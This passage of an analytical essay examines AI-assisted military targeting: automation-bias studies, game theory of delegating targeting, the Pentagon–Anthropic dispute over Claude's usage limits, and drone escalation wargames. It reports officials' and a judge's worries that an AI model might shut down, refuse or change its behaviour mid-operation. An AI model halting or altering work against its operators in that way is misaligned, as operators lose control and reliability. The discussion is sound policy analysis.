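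The officers also linked the number of targets to the price of weapons. Lavender's list was useful partly because the army had cheap weapons to use against the people on it. The officers said the army preferred unguided bombs for suspected junior members because it did not want to waste expensive ones on them. The unguided bombs were less accurate and could bring down a whole building on the people inside.

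The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal rules. Outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts without seeing records of individual approvals. The six officers gave a detailed account, but they all spoke anonymously to the same journalist.

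### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers may defer to software even when they have time to think. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then saw advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, described as either highly competent or less so, and they could change their answer.

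In the study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Giving reviewers in an armed force a short introduction to AI might therefore make them more trusting without making them better at finding errors. But the participants were members of the public judging imaginary aircraft, so the study is better evidence of who is prone to the bias than of how often a trained officer would approve a bad target.

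In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to a decision to kill. Participants briefly saw images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to just over 50 percent.

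Experts also defer to AI suggestions, though less than inexperienced people do. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 45 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

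Training may not fully protect people from wrong AI advice. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, access to advice from a language model. Doctors who received wrong advice on half of the cases scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those who received only correct advice.

The evidence that time pressure makes people defer to AI is weaker. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without time pressure. In 7 percent of cases, the experts dropped a correct first estimate after wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, although it seemed to make the errors larger. Overall, the experts did better with AI than without it. Two seconds would still be too short to examine a target,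 but we should not assume that every shorter deadline makes reviewers much more likely to accept wrong advice.

Laboratory studies could understate the problem because they often make the machine wrong in a quarter or half of the cases, which gives people a chance to become suspicious. A reviewer whose system has been right 200 times in a row has less reason to look hard at the next proposal. However, a soldier who knows that a mistake could kill a child has a stronger motive to check carefully than a volunteer in an experiment. No published test shows which effect is stronger.

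### One thousand proposals

Even when a person approves every strike, the number of wrong targets that get through depends on how carefully reviewers check them. In an invented example, a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong because they are not military. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the wrong ones, they remove 30 and leave 20. If they are in a hurry and catch only 10 percent, they remove five and leave 45.

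Better software could make up for worse review. If reviewers caught 10 percent of the wrong targets, about 20 would remain if the system had proposed 22 wrong targets instead of 50. So in this example, a military that cut review time would need software that makes fewer than half as many errors to keep the result the same.

A second reviewer may help less if both reviewers rely on the same faulty source. Two people who each catch 60 percent of errors independently would leave eight of the 50. But if ten of the errors come from an old database that both reviewers trust, as at Minab, neither will find those ten, and about 16 errors would remain. A check against a separate source, such as a new satellite image or a business directory, would help more than a third person reading the same record.

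A force that strikes more targets can also make more wrongful attacks, even if its error rate falls. For example, analysts working without AI might prepare 100 targets in the same time and get eight of them wrong. With the system and careful reviewers, the force might strike 970 targets and get 20 wrong. Its error rate would fall from 8 percent to about 2 percent, but it would make two and a half times as many wrongful attacks.

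### Could the software protect civilians?

Defenders of targeting support systems can cite Minab as evidence. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and a list of Iranian businesses included the school. Software could compare old and new images of every target on a list each morning, which people do not have time to do. It could also have connected the analyst's forgotten note to the target file.

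This argument is plausible, but the military did not use AI this way in time. When the missile hit the school, Maven was already in use, including at the agency that supplies the satellite imagery for checking targets. Computer vision could compare images of a suspicious site, but normally only after a human reviewer had flagged it. Automatic checking would also produce false alarms, and commanders under pressure might start to ignore the alarms. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warned Albergotti of the risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review".

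Even critics such as the advocacy group ARI accept that AI can process information at a scale and speed that no human team can match. A military could use the time saved to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets. If it has cheap weapons that need only coordinates, it will be tempted to attack more.

Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders in 2025 about cutting the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. They all wanted to keep it, but he cut it anyway. By August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of it. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and built an AI assistant to speed up the remaining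 work.

Those records matter because they could help test the claim that AI reduces harm. A military could log each proposal's source, the reviewer's decision and the time it took, then have independent investigators establish what each strike hit. It would need to count total civilian harm as well as harm per strike, because the total could rise with more strikes even if each one harmed fewer civilians. During exercises, it could also plant known errors in the target list and count how many the reviewers catch, which would replace the invented 60 and 10 percent with measured figures.

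The most direct test would use the target list for Iran as it stood on 27 February. Two groups of analysts could check a sample of it, one with AI and one without, both using only the images and records available that day. The Pentagon could then compare how many schools, clinics and homes each group found, how many military targets each wrongly removed, and whether either group took the school in Minab off the list.

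## Does military competition force states to delegate targeting?

A government might want people to choose every target and still hand the choice to software, because it expects its rivals to do so. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Letting software choose targets adds fighting power.
2. Rivals will do it.
3. No state can verify that another is holding back.
4. Falling behind is worse than the risks of delegating.

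If all four are true, every state delegates, including those that would prefer a world in which nobody did.

Analysts have made parts of this argument for years. In *Military Trends and the Future of Warfare*, Morgan and Cohen (2020) wrote for RAND that the United States "cannot afford to not develop artificial intelligence" while China and Russia pursue it. But a state can develop AI to steer drones and sort intelligence while people still choose the targets. Scharre comes closer to the full argument in *Hyperwar*, where he imagines a "singularity" in warfare, in which AI changes battle so much that people can no longer keep up. A state that still waited for human approval would then be at a serious disadvantage.

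### A game with two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to let software choose targets. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a simple model that game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, states A and B each choose whether to delegate targeting or hold back. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by holding back. A does better by delegating in both cases, and so does B, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

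Now suppose that the weapons are unreliable, so that delegating alone pays only 2.5. If A expects B to restrain, A does better to restrain too, and mutual restraint is stable. Mutual delegation is also stable, because restraining alone still pays only 1. Each state's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If p is the probability that B restrains and T is the payoff from delegating alone, A can expect

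restraining: 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

delegating: Tp + 2(1 − p) = 2 + (T − 2)p

When T is below 3, restraint is the better choice for A if p, the probability it assigns to B also showing restraint, is greater than 1/(4 − T). This threshold is about 67 percent when T is 2.5 and 50 percent when T is 2. When T is 3 or more, restraint is never the better choice, however much A trusts B.

The second game assumes that unreliable weapons lower a state's payoff less when its rival has delegated too. If errors subtracted 1.5 points in both cases, mutual delegation would give each state only 0.5, while restraining alone would give 1. Neither state would then delegate, whatever it expected the other to do. The assumption fits a state that is losing a war, and would accept many errors to survive, better than it fits a state at peace.

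Better defences can change the payoffs too. If cheap decoys fool the drones of a state that delegates alone, that state gains less and its rival suffers less. Once the payoff for restraining alone rises above 2 and the payoff for delegating alone falls below 3, both states do better by restraining.

A's choice also depends on how soon B finds out and how much A values later years. Suppose the states choose again every year with the original payoffs, and B delegates permanently once it learns that A has done so. A gains one point for each year that B does not know and loses one point every year after that. If B finds out after one year, A should hold back as long as it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If B takes five years, A would have to value each year at least 87 percent as much as the year before for holding back to be worthwhile. A government that fears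 defeat within months has little reason to care about later years.

### How much power does delegation add?

The right comparison for a force that delegates targeting is the best force that people could still control, which may be nearly as strong. In the earlier Lanchester example, letting each person direct 20 drones instead of four achieved 95 percent of the saving that came from removing people altogether. Delegation could offer a much larger advantage where jamming cuts every communications link or a defender has only seconds to fire.

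Cheap drones also cannot run the best software. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reports that the best object detection models for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about a scene are still too slow for combat on such drones. A larger drone can carry a better computer, but it costs more, so the army can buy fewer. Steckler thinks sustained research could remove many of these limits, which would make delegation more tempting.

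Even a large gain in speed may not win a war. Steckler cites an American intelligence official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. If those figures are right, the system could process more than ten times the 462 targets a day that American forces struck early in the Iran war. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, observes that the bombing has struggled to produce good strategic results, and more targets would not have solved that problem.

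### Are rivals delegating?

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) argues that Russia and China accept risks that Western armed forces avoid. His main example is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers had documented about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, and Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of Lancets hit their targets. Ruzic says the manufacturer responds to operators' complaints within weeks, while Western weapons programmes typically take five to ten years.

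He also writes that Russian software selects targets without meaningful human review, but does not say how often. In a January 2026 strike he describes, reconnaissance drones sent the coordinates of a Ukrainian anti-aircraft gun before a Lancet destroyed it. The hit rate therefore cannot show how much Russia gained by letting software choose targets.

Ruzic's evidence on China comes partly from Wang Ronghui, who developed a theory of "dissipative warfare" in the Chinese military's newspaper in 2023 and 2025. It aims to create disorder faster than an opponent's procedures can handle. In Ruzic's reading, Wang treats the delay from human review as an opening to attack. This is good evidence that at least one Chinese theorist sees human approval as a weakness, but weak evidence of what Chinese weapons do. Ruzic acknowledges that he has to infer how China develops military AI because its institutions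 are opaque.

The delay Wang wants to exploit also includes certification and audits, which a state can shorten without letting software choose targets. Most of Ruzic's advice to the Pentagon is of this kind. He recommends faster contracts, more attention to the cost of each effect on the enemy, and battlefield trials with allies.

The third premise is stronger. Outsiders can count drones, but they may not notice a software update that removes the need for human approval. Without a treaty that solves this problem, a cautious government can still develop and test the software while keeping a person approving attacks until a war makes that impossible, so it loses less by waiting. But to a suspicious rival, this preparation looks much like delegation.

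### Ukraine's argument from survival

Ukraine has a better reason to delegate targeting than almost any other state, because it is fighting an invasion by a much larger country. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He expects this to conflict with international law to some extent. He also calls the promise of a human in the loop "nonsensical", because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine.

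Ukraine would lose little by removing operators if Hoskins is right about them. But people sometimes catch the software's errors, as the American commanders did when their drones flagged white pickups for attack.

There is also a moral argument for delegation, since a drone that needs no pilot nearby can keep a soldier out of danger. Ruzic reports that Fedorov, the former defence minister, wanted robots to take over all the fighting so that no people would be left in the most dangerous areas. But robots could do much of this fighting under remote control, so protecting soldiers does not by itself justify letting robots choose targets.

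The argument from survival justifies delegating targeting only where doing so helps Ukraine survive. It is weak where a pilot can steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable, and much stronger where the target is distant, moving and beyond the reach of any radio link. The Ukrainian defence ministry's rules still forbid full autonomy and require a person to verify targets, although UNITED24 Media also writes that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons.

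After more than four years of full-scale war in Ukraine, drones that choose their own targets are probably a few percent of those in use at most. This is the best evidence against the claim that competition forces states to delegate targeting, because few states will ever be under more pressure than Ukraine, and it has mostly kept people in charge. It may have done so partly because the software is not good enough yet, in which case its restraint could end when the software improves. Ukraine's tests over Crimea suggest that it wants to be ready to delegate when that happens.

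### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the United States, a dispute over contract terms made this pressure public. Anthropic had always barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

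In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

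Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and made it formal on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, by email that "we are very close here".

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic opposed using current models in fully autonomous weapons because it did not believe they were reliable enough and thought this use would endanger American troops and civilians. Amodei said that the company had offered to help make such weapons more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic's objection was therefore to current models and safeguards, and could lapse if they improved. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei added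 that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic wanted to rule out only two broad kinds of use.

Hegseth saw this as an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael gave more specific reasons in his memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war, and objected that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Media reports in the court record linked the executive's questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use of Claude.

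Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Lin set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She found that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's warning that "overly constrained" models could shut down and cause important operations to fail.

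The findings about the technology are easier to reconcile than the results. Katsas's majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon will need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion, not for a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

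The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

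None of this shows that the Pentagon wanted Claude to choose targets by itself. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", the radio station WFMD reports. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to add limits beyond those in the law and its own policy. But Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, so "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon free to change its mind about such weapons.

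The dispute is better evidence of competition among suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised its concerns. Steckler reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded, and that both faced criticism and resignations. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its position is much like that of a state that exercises restraint alone, because it bears the loss while the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Lin acknowledged that the government may choose another supplier even if Anthropic wins in court.

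### Weapons that commanders can trust

Some of the risks of delegation reduce a state's power, because a weapon that attacks the wrong things is less effective. This weakens the fourth premise, which assumes that a state can accept the risks of delegation in exchange for power.

Friendly fire can reduce the military advantage of delegating targeting. Suppose that delegation lets an army destroy 30 more enemy vehicles in a battle, but its drones mistake 5 percent of its own 400 vehicles for the enemy's. Losing those 20 vehicles reduces its advantage from 30 vehicles to 10. It may lose the remaining advantage if its troops become afraid to advance while the drones are searching. The army can reduce this danger by keeping its drones far from its own troops, but then they can't help in close fighting.

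Deception can be just as damaging. Steckler recounts that US Marines once defeated an AI camera by hiding under cardboard boxes or posing as trees. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat. Drones that share software may all fall for the same decoy. A pilot who is fooled wastes one drone and can warn other pilots, who can change what they look for the same afternoon.

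Commanders therefore have military reasons to want weapons they can predict and recall. Michael, for example, objected in his memorandum to relying on a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or change its behaviour mid-operation. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other black-box AI model. If so, much of Michael's worry applies to any supplier's model, and it would be more serious if that model chose targets with nobody checking.

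The risk of losing control makes delegating targeting less attractive in many battles, but commanders may still choose it in some. A commander who expects to lose without autonomous weapons may use them even if they are unpredictable, and a weapon that no one can recall may still be useful where there are no friendly troops or civilians.

### Command, factories and habits

A state that adopts AI also has to decide who gives the orders. Faster computers could let a distant headquarters direct every unit, or let each unit act by itself. Burdette and colleagues recommended using AI in ways that take advantage of *mission command*, in which a senior commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Headquarters and local units would then continue to share command, which counts against the idea that AI must concentrate decisions in one fast machine. But a local commander could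 still delegate the choice of targets to software, so the recommendation leaves open whether a person must approve each one.

Organisations also change slowly. Steckler identifies eight barriers to military AI: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration with other systems, and oversight. Cultural barriers can be as hard to overcome as technical ones. The US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones for about a decade, continuing until 2025 even though some units had started deploying without the drones. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army named its top aviation battalion partly for its commitment to the pairing.

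The Replicator programme had trouble with both bureaucracy and manufacturing. It had no budget line of its own, so the armed services controlled the money and made it use their existing contracts. Most of the drones it had delivered by August 2025 were Switchblades at about $100,000 each. American manufacturers also pay far more for parts and labour than their Ukrainian competitors. One told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because weapons makers there cannot use Chinese components. LUCAS is an exception, since a small company won a $30 million contract for it in summer 2025 and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

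These barriers are good evidence that states do not automatically acquire the same weapons as their rivals. They are weaker evidence that people will keep choosing targets, because most of them slow the purchase of drones of any kind, and an army that already owns drones with cameras and onboard computers may need only new software to delegate targeting. Steckler thinks software is easier to build and spread than hardware, though it still has to get through testing and institutional resistance. He also expects that a total war with a country such as China would lower most of the barriers, though some industrial and technical ones would remain.

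### Gradual delegation and deliberate policy

An army at war can delegate targeting through many small decisions rather than the single one represented in the game. It might first let software steer a drone into a target that a pilot has selected. Later the software marks likely targets and the pilot accepts nearly all of them. Then, because jamming keeps breaking the pilot's link to the drone, the army allows the drone to attack a marked target if the link fails. Eventually pilots launch drones without expecting a link. Each change solves an urgent problem, and the army may reach this point without any minister having decided that machines should choose whom to kill.

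Ukraine has taken several of these steps while its rules still require a person to verify the target. Ruzic argues that countries at peace cannot copy the way Ukraine develops weapons, because it depends on an existential threat that makes people accept unusual risks. If he is right, Ukraine's experience is a better guide to what other states would do in a desperate war than to what competition requires of them now.

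Hegseth's order of January 2026 was a deliberate choice. He issued it in writing before the war with Iran began, and it applied to every AI contract, including those that did not involve weapons. He could have kept the old terms, under which the Pentagon had been using Claude since 2024, or allowed exceptions for particular uses. Competition with China may explain why he wanted more freedom, but it did not require the wording he chose for the contracts. Congress, the courts and voters can challenge a written order more easily than a series of software updates at the front.

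## Do massed autonomous weapons make escalation more likely?

States probably use force more readily when they can send drones instead of people. But leaders tend to respond less violently to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crew, so more frequent attacks need not lead to more wars. Most of the evidence concerns single drones flown by remote pilots, and much less of it concerns large numbers of weapons that choose their own targets.

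A conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope. A government may use force in a dispute it would otherwise have left to diplomats. A crisis in which two sides have exchanged a few shots may turn into a war. A war may also come to involve other countries, new kinds of target or nuclear weapons.

### Lower costs and more frequent attacks

States have a reason to settle their disputes because wars are deadly and expensive. In *Blood and Robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke points out that this reason weakens if a state can fight with little loss of life.

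Suppose that two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it. If fighting would cost each state 20, each expects to gain 40 from a war and will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much. An equal split gives each 50, so both prefer it to war. If drones reduce the cost of fighting to 5 and both states remain just as overconfident, each expects to gain 55 from a war and demands at least that much. No division of the territory can satisfy both, so they fight.

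However, drones don't always keep casualties low, as the war in Ukraine shows. A leader who expects the enemy to have as many drones may think that using them would save few lives.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation finished in 2023, models two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving a state's chance of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would add only marginally to the incentive to fight.

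The dissertation also tested whether robotic weapons would make Russians more supportive of a military intervention, and found no significant effect. Moral arguments influenced them most. This is some evidence against the idea that people will support a war because robots will fight it. However, it comes from a single hypothetical scenario, and Russia's government depends less on public support than an elected government does.

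Governments seem more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft. About 100 countries now have military drones, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, and many have used them in disputes that fell short of war. Reuters interviewed 15 officials, executives and analysts in India and Pakistan, according to StratNews Global's *India-Pakistan Drone Skirmishes Signal New Era In Regional Military Rivalry*. Two of the 15 expected more drone attacks because small drones can hit targets without risking personnel or provoking uncontrollable escalation.

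### When a state loses a drone

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison suggests that states may retaliate less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, but the jet was Russia's second loss in two months, and Russia may have been running out of patience.

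Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, at a time of high tension. The drone cost $130 million, but the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a broader war. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone", and that a crew would have made a big difference. But the next day he wrote that he had called off airstrikes only ten minutes before they were due, because killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

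The best experimental evidence comes from *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), a study of 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

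None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. One of the drone teams moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another planned to send fighters along with its drones and threatened to use force next time. Players joked about the lost Predator, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer on one of the other teams said "the gloves are off."

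Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven would have recommended strikes regardless of which kind of plane they had lost, the chance that those three would be the teams assigned the crewed plane is one in 35.

The two versions of the game differed both in whether the aircraft had a crew and in whether anyone died. Lin-Greenberg separated these two factors in a survey of 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. Some read that the pilot had been killed, and others that the pilot had survived. Even when the pilot survived, officers on average chose harsher responses than they did for a drone, which suggests that they see an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself.

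These games show how American officers might advise a commander to retaliate, but not how the crisis would end, because no team played Katunia. Elected leaders might care more about public opinion, and officers from other countries might see a lost drone differently. Players also know that nobody will die in the exercise. Wargames can show that a response is plausible and why people chose it, but they cannot show how often it would happen in real crises.

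The results are also hard to extend to massed weapons. Each team had lost one unarmed aircraft, and a team that had lost 200 drones might have reacted much more strongly. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken when repeated losses damage a state's ability to operate. That would happen sooner to a state with few drones, so large stocks could make restraint easier. But this applies only to the state that loses the drones. If 500 drones attack a base and kill 50 soldiers, the soldiers' government has little reason to care that the drones had no crews.

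### More incidents, each less dangerous

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones encourage leaders to use force but that the resulting clashes are less likely to grow. Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, an account of one of Lin-Greenberg's talks, calls these the moral hazard effect and the escalation control effect. Both arise because a state loses little when a drone is destroyed.

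Restraint after a loss can also encourage attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones when they thought retaliation was unlikely. NATO countries have behaved similarly. They usually try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without trying to shoot them down.

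Whether drones raise the total risk of war depends on how many more incidents they cause and how much less dangerous each one is. Suppose that ten incidents between crewed aircraft each have a 2 percent chance of leading to war. The chance of at least one war is about 18 percent. If drones produce four times as many incidents but each is only a quarter as dangerous, the chance is still about 18 percent. With ten times as many incidents at that lower risk, it rises to 39 percent. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But restraint after individual losses does not prove that drones make war less likely overall, because a state with thousands of drones can sustain many more incidents.

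### The advantage of striking first

Lanchester's square law shows why a government might be tempted to attack before its rival does. Suppose that two equal forces of 100 aircraft face each other. If they fight on even terms, they destroy each other. If one side strikes first and destroys 30 of the other's aircraft on the ground, 100 aircraft then fight 70, and the striker has

√(100² − 70²) = √5,100 ≈ 71

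aircraft left when the other side has none. Destroying 30 aircraft at the start therefore saves the striker 71 of its own. Under the linear law it would save only 30. Hughes's salvo model also rewards a side that can deliver its full attack before it suffers any damage.

This can make fear of an attack a reason to attack. Suppose a government has 100 aircraft and cares only about how many it has left. If it waits, it keeps all 100 if its rival also waits and loses them all if its rival strikes. If it strikes first, it keeps 71. Striking first is then the better choice if it thinks its rival is more than 29 percent likely to strike. Most governments also care about what a war would do to their people and cities. If the government considered that damage as bad as losing another 50 aircraft, no matter who struck first, the threshold would rise to just over 50 percent.

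Spreading aircraft out reduces the reward for striking first. The table shows how much better the victim's remaining aircraft would have to be, on average, to fight the striker to a draw.

| Aircraft lost in the first strike | Striker's aircraft left after the battle | Quality ratio the victim needs for a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 44 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.06 |

A loss of three aircraft seems to give the striker a comfortable victory only because the forces were exactly equal. A 6 percent advantage in the quality of the victim's aircraft would cancel the striker's advantage, and no planner can measure quality that precisely before a war. After a loss of 30, the victim's aircraft would have to be twice as good. Dispersion that cuts the loss from 30 to three therefore removes any advantage that a cautious government could count on.

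Reserves can help too, if they arrive in time. If the victim brings up 30 hidden aircraft before the main battle, the sides are equal again. If those 30 arrive after the striker has destroyed the other 70, the striker's 71 survivors defeat them with about 65 left. The victim would need 72 late reserves to win. Reserves also help less if the striker has its own. With 30 more on each side, the striker fights 130 against 100 and ends with about 83.

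The calculation so far assumes that the striker loses nothing in its first attack, but a one-way drone destroys itself. If each side has 100 drones and one uses 30 to destroy 30 of the other's, both have 70 left and neither has an advantage. If the defence stops 80 percent, the striker would need 150 drones to hit 30 separate targets, which is more than it has. The striker gains an advantage in numbers only if each drone it uses destroys more than one enemy drone on average. That might be possible when the enemy crowds its drones into a warehouse, but not when it stores them separately.

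Cheap drones are more useful for striking first when the targets are expensive weapons kept close together. An attacker that uses five $35,000 drones to destroy one $80 million fighter spends only $175,000 on drones. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones hidden in trucks to damage Russian bombers parked in the open at distant airfields. The two countries were already at war, but a state planning to start a war could try the same method.

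An opening attack can also fail badly. India sent drones against Pakistani radars on 8 May 2025, during a four-day conflict. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* describes the number of air defence systems neutralised as almost negligible compared with the number of drones launched. A government that expected the same result would have little reason to strike first. Massed drones therefore make a first strike most tempting when the target is expensive, concentrated and poorly defended, and much less tempting when both sides rely on dispersed drones.

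### Machines that respond to each other

Scharre worries about a "flash war" in which autonomous weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast. Investigators blamed similar reactions between trading programs for a 2010 crash in which the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 9 percent within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour.

The danger of escalation comes from combining speed with a rule that makes the weapons hit back harder. Suppose that two automatic systems face each other across a border, and each responds within a minute with 1.2 times as many drones as have just attacked it. If the clash starts with ten drones, the twentieth response involves about 380. A leader who needs 20 minutes to find out what has happened would discover a battle already under way. If each system instead responds with 0.8 times as many, the clash dies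 out after about 11 minutes, even though the responses are just as fast.

Large stocks let such a clash go further. If the two sides had only 50 one-way drones each, one side would run out at the fifth response, but with 2,000 each, both could continue past the twentieth.

Cheap long-range drones are slow enough to give leaders time to intervene. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone takes about five and a half hours to fly 1,000 kilometres. A flash war is therefore more plausible between ships or armies that are close together, or between fast missiles and automatic defences, than between distant countries launching Shahed drones at each other.

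RAND looked for such effects in a wargame that it published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Its future scenario set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea, all equipped with autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, gives a move-by-move account:

1. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players were bewildered, and the blockade failed.
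2. China then tried to stop Japanese civilian ships from leaving port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
3. The United States and Japan sent aircraft to hunt Chinese submarines, and China shot down some that had no crew.
4. The allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
5. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties.

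RAND's researchers concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Judging by the account, the escalation may also have happened because the Americans did not understand the blockade and China apparently thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. The allies held back at first when they lost only machines, as Lin-Greenberg would predict, but the losses mounted until they decided to kill people. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead author, Yuna Wong, recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

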